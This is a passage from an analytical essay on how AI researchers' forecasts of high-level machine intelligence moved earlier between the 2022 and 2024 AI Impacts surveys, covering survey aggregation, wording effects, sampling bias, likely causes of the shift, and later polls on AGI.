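The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

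Published accounts of the 2022 forecast differ by about a year, which is too little to matter here. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 36.6 years, or 2059 when counted from the summer of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a 13-year change between the two surveys, which implies a 2022 forecast of 2060.

The last column shows how abrupt the change was. If nobody changed their mind about the date, the time remaining would shrink by one year every year. From 2016 to 2022 it shrank by 8 years in about 6, only slightly faster than that, even though GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM all came out in that period. Then it shrank by 13 years in 14 months, and by another 6 years in the 14 months after that.

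A shift of 12 or 13 years in the result doesn't mean that a typical researcher moved by that much. The survey asks each person for several dates or probabilities and fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through the answers. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that researcher i gives to high-level machine intelligence by year t, the combined forecast is the average

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

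and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. Take an invented panel of 100 people. If 48 are certain that it will happen by 2045 and 52 are certain that it won't happen before 2060, the published date falls after 2060. If three people switch sides, it falls to 2045 or earlier. Real respondents spread their probabilities out, so the actual figure is far less jumpy, but it could still have moved because some researchers changed their minds a lot and most of them hardly at all.

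The dates are not very reliable, because they depend heavily on the question's wording. Other respondents estimated when every occupation could be fully automated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an even chance of this by 2164 in the 2022 survey and by 2116 in the 2023 survey, and Portfolio gives 2098 for the 2024 survey. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why. The shift toward earlier dates since 2022 is better supported, because the answers to both versions of the question moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

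The result could also have shifted because different people answered. The 2022 survey drew respondents from two conferences, while the later ones drew them from six publication venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. That bias would produce a shift only if optimists became more willing to reply after ChatGPT.

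Portfolio reports that for the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the true average for the field would be earlier than 2042.

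### What moved the forecasts?

The largest shift in experts' expectations came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT's answers to everyday questions may have contributed, but in those 14 months OpenAI also released GPT-4, models became much more useful for writing code, and AI went from a specialist subject to front-page news. The survey measured expectations once before these changes and once after, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

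The timing is also evidence against common sense as the main cause. Much of the improvement on everyday questions had already come by the summer of 2022, with PaLM and text-davinci-002, yet the forecast was still 2059. If researchers had been waiting for progress on common sense, some of the shift should have appeared then. They may not have noticed the progress, since few people outside Google could use PaLM and a benchmark score is easier to ignore than a conversation. In that case, the forecasts moved in 2023 partly because researchers had finally tried the models themselves.

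Researchers also expected 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones earlier than in the previous survey, according to IFLScience, which quotes the 2023 paper. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* names three with at least an even chance of being reached by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song that passes for a new one by a popular musician, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model. Two of these are programming work, and seeing GPT-4 write software was a more direct reason to bring those dates forward than seeing it answer common-sense questions.

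The further five-year shift in experts' expectations by December 2024 is even harder to attribute to better common-sense answers, because models had been answering everyday questions well for two years by then and researchers were no longer surprised by it.

Asking respondents for their reasons would help, though people are often wrong about what changed their minds. It would be better to show a random half of them the old and new answers to a set of everyday questions just before they make their predictions. If both halves forecast the same dates, the answers would have little influence of their own, at least on people who had already heard about ChatGPT.

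Experts don't seem to have overreacted, at least in their expectations for the near future. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had expected even less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The result supports Todd's 2025 argument that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also reports that his own forecasts were too low.

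Superforecasters don't always predict later dates than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster's date was 2028. But even if these short-term software forecasts prove accurate, the long-term forecasts of when AI will be able to do every task could still be wrong.

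### Arguments that something is missing

The evidence is thinnest on whether experts now put less trust in arguments of the form "a language model will never do this". Some of those arguments plainly deserve less than they got. Suppose that a reader in 2022 gave a 70% chance to the view that text can't teach a model everyday physical facts. If that view is right, a model has perhaps a 5% chance of doing well on a large set of new questions about such facts, and if it is wrong, perhaps 60%. After the model does well, the reader's confidence should be

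(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 16%

The figures are invented, but the drop is steep because a claim that something will never happen rules out so much. Someone who had said that models would struggle with these questions for years would have had to revise their view less.

The same result should hardly change the reader's view of whether language models will lead to capable robots. People on both sides can by now expect good answers to written questions, so another good answer isn't evidence for either side. The result might still make the reader warier of the assumption the two arguments share, that a model can't learn what nobody writes down. But LeCun has further reasons for doubt about robots that don't depend on this assumption, since moving a plate takes practice as well as facts.

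Many researchers still think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will require a fundamental discovery. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 52% thought AGI needs such a discovery, 19% thought current methods are enough, and 26% thought they might be. Only 4% thought AGI is impossible, and 22% thought it already exists.

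The 19% is close to the 17% who believed in scaling in 2022, but the two figures don't show a trend. The earlier statement was about solving problems in NLP, and the later one was about AGI. The poll is also small enough for its 52% to be off by about 10 points, and "current methods" now include much that nobody was using in 2022. The poll suggests that most of these researchers expect machines to reach AGI eventually, but not by continuing with current methods.
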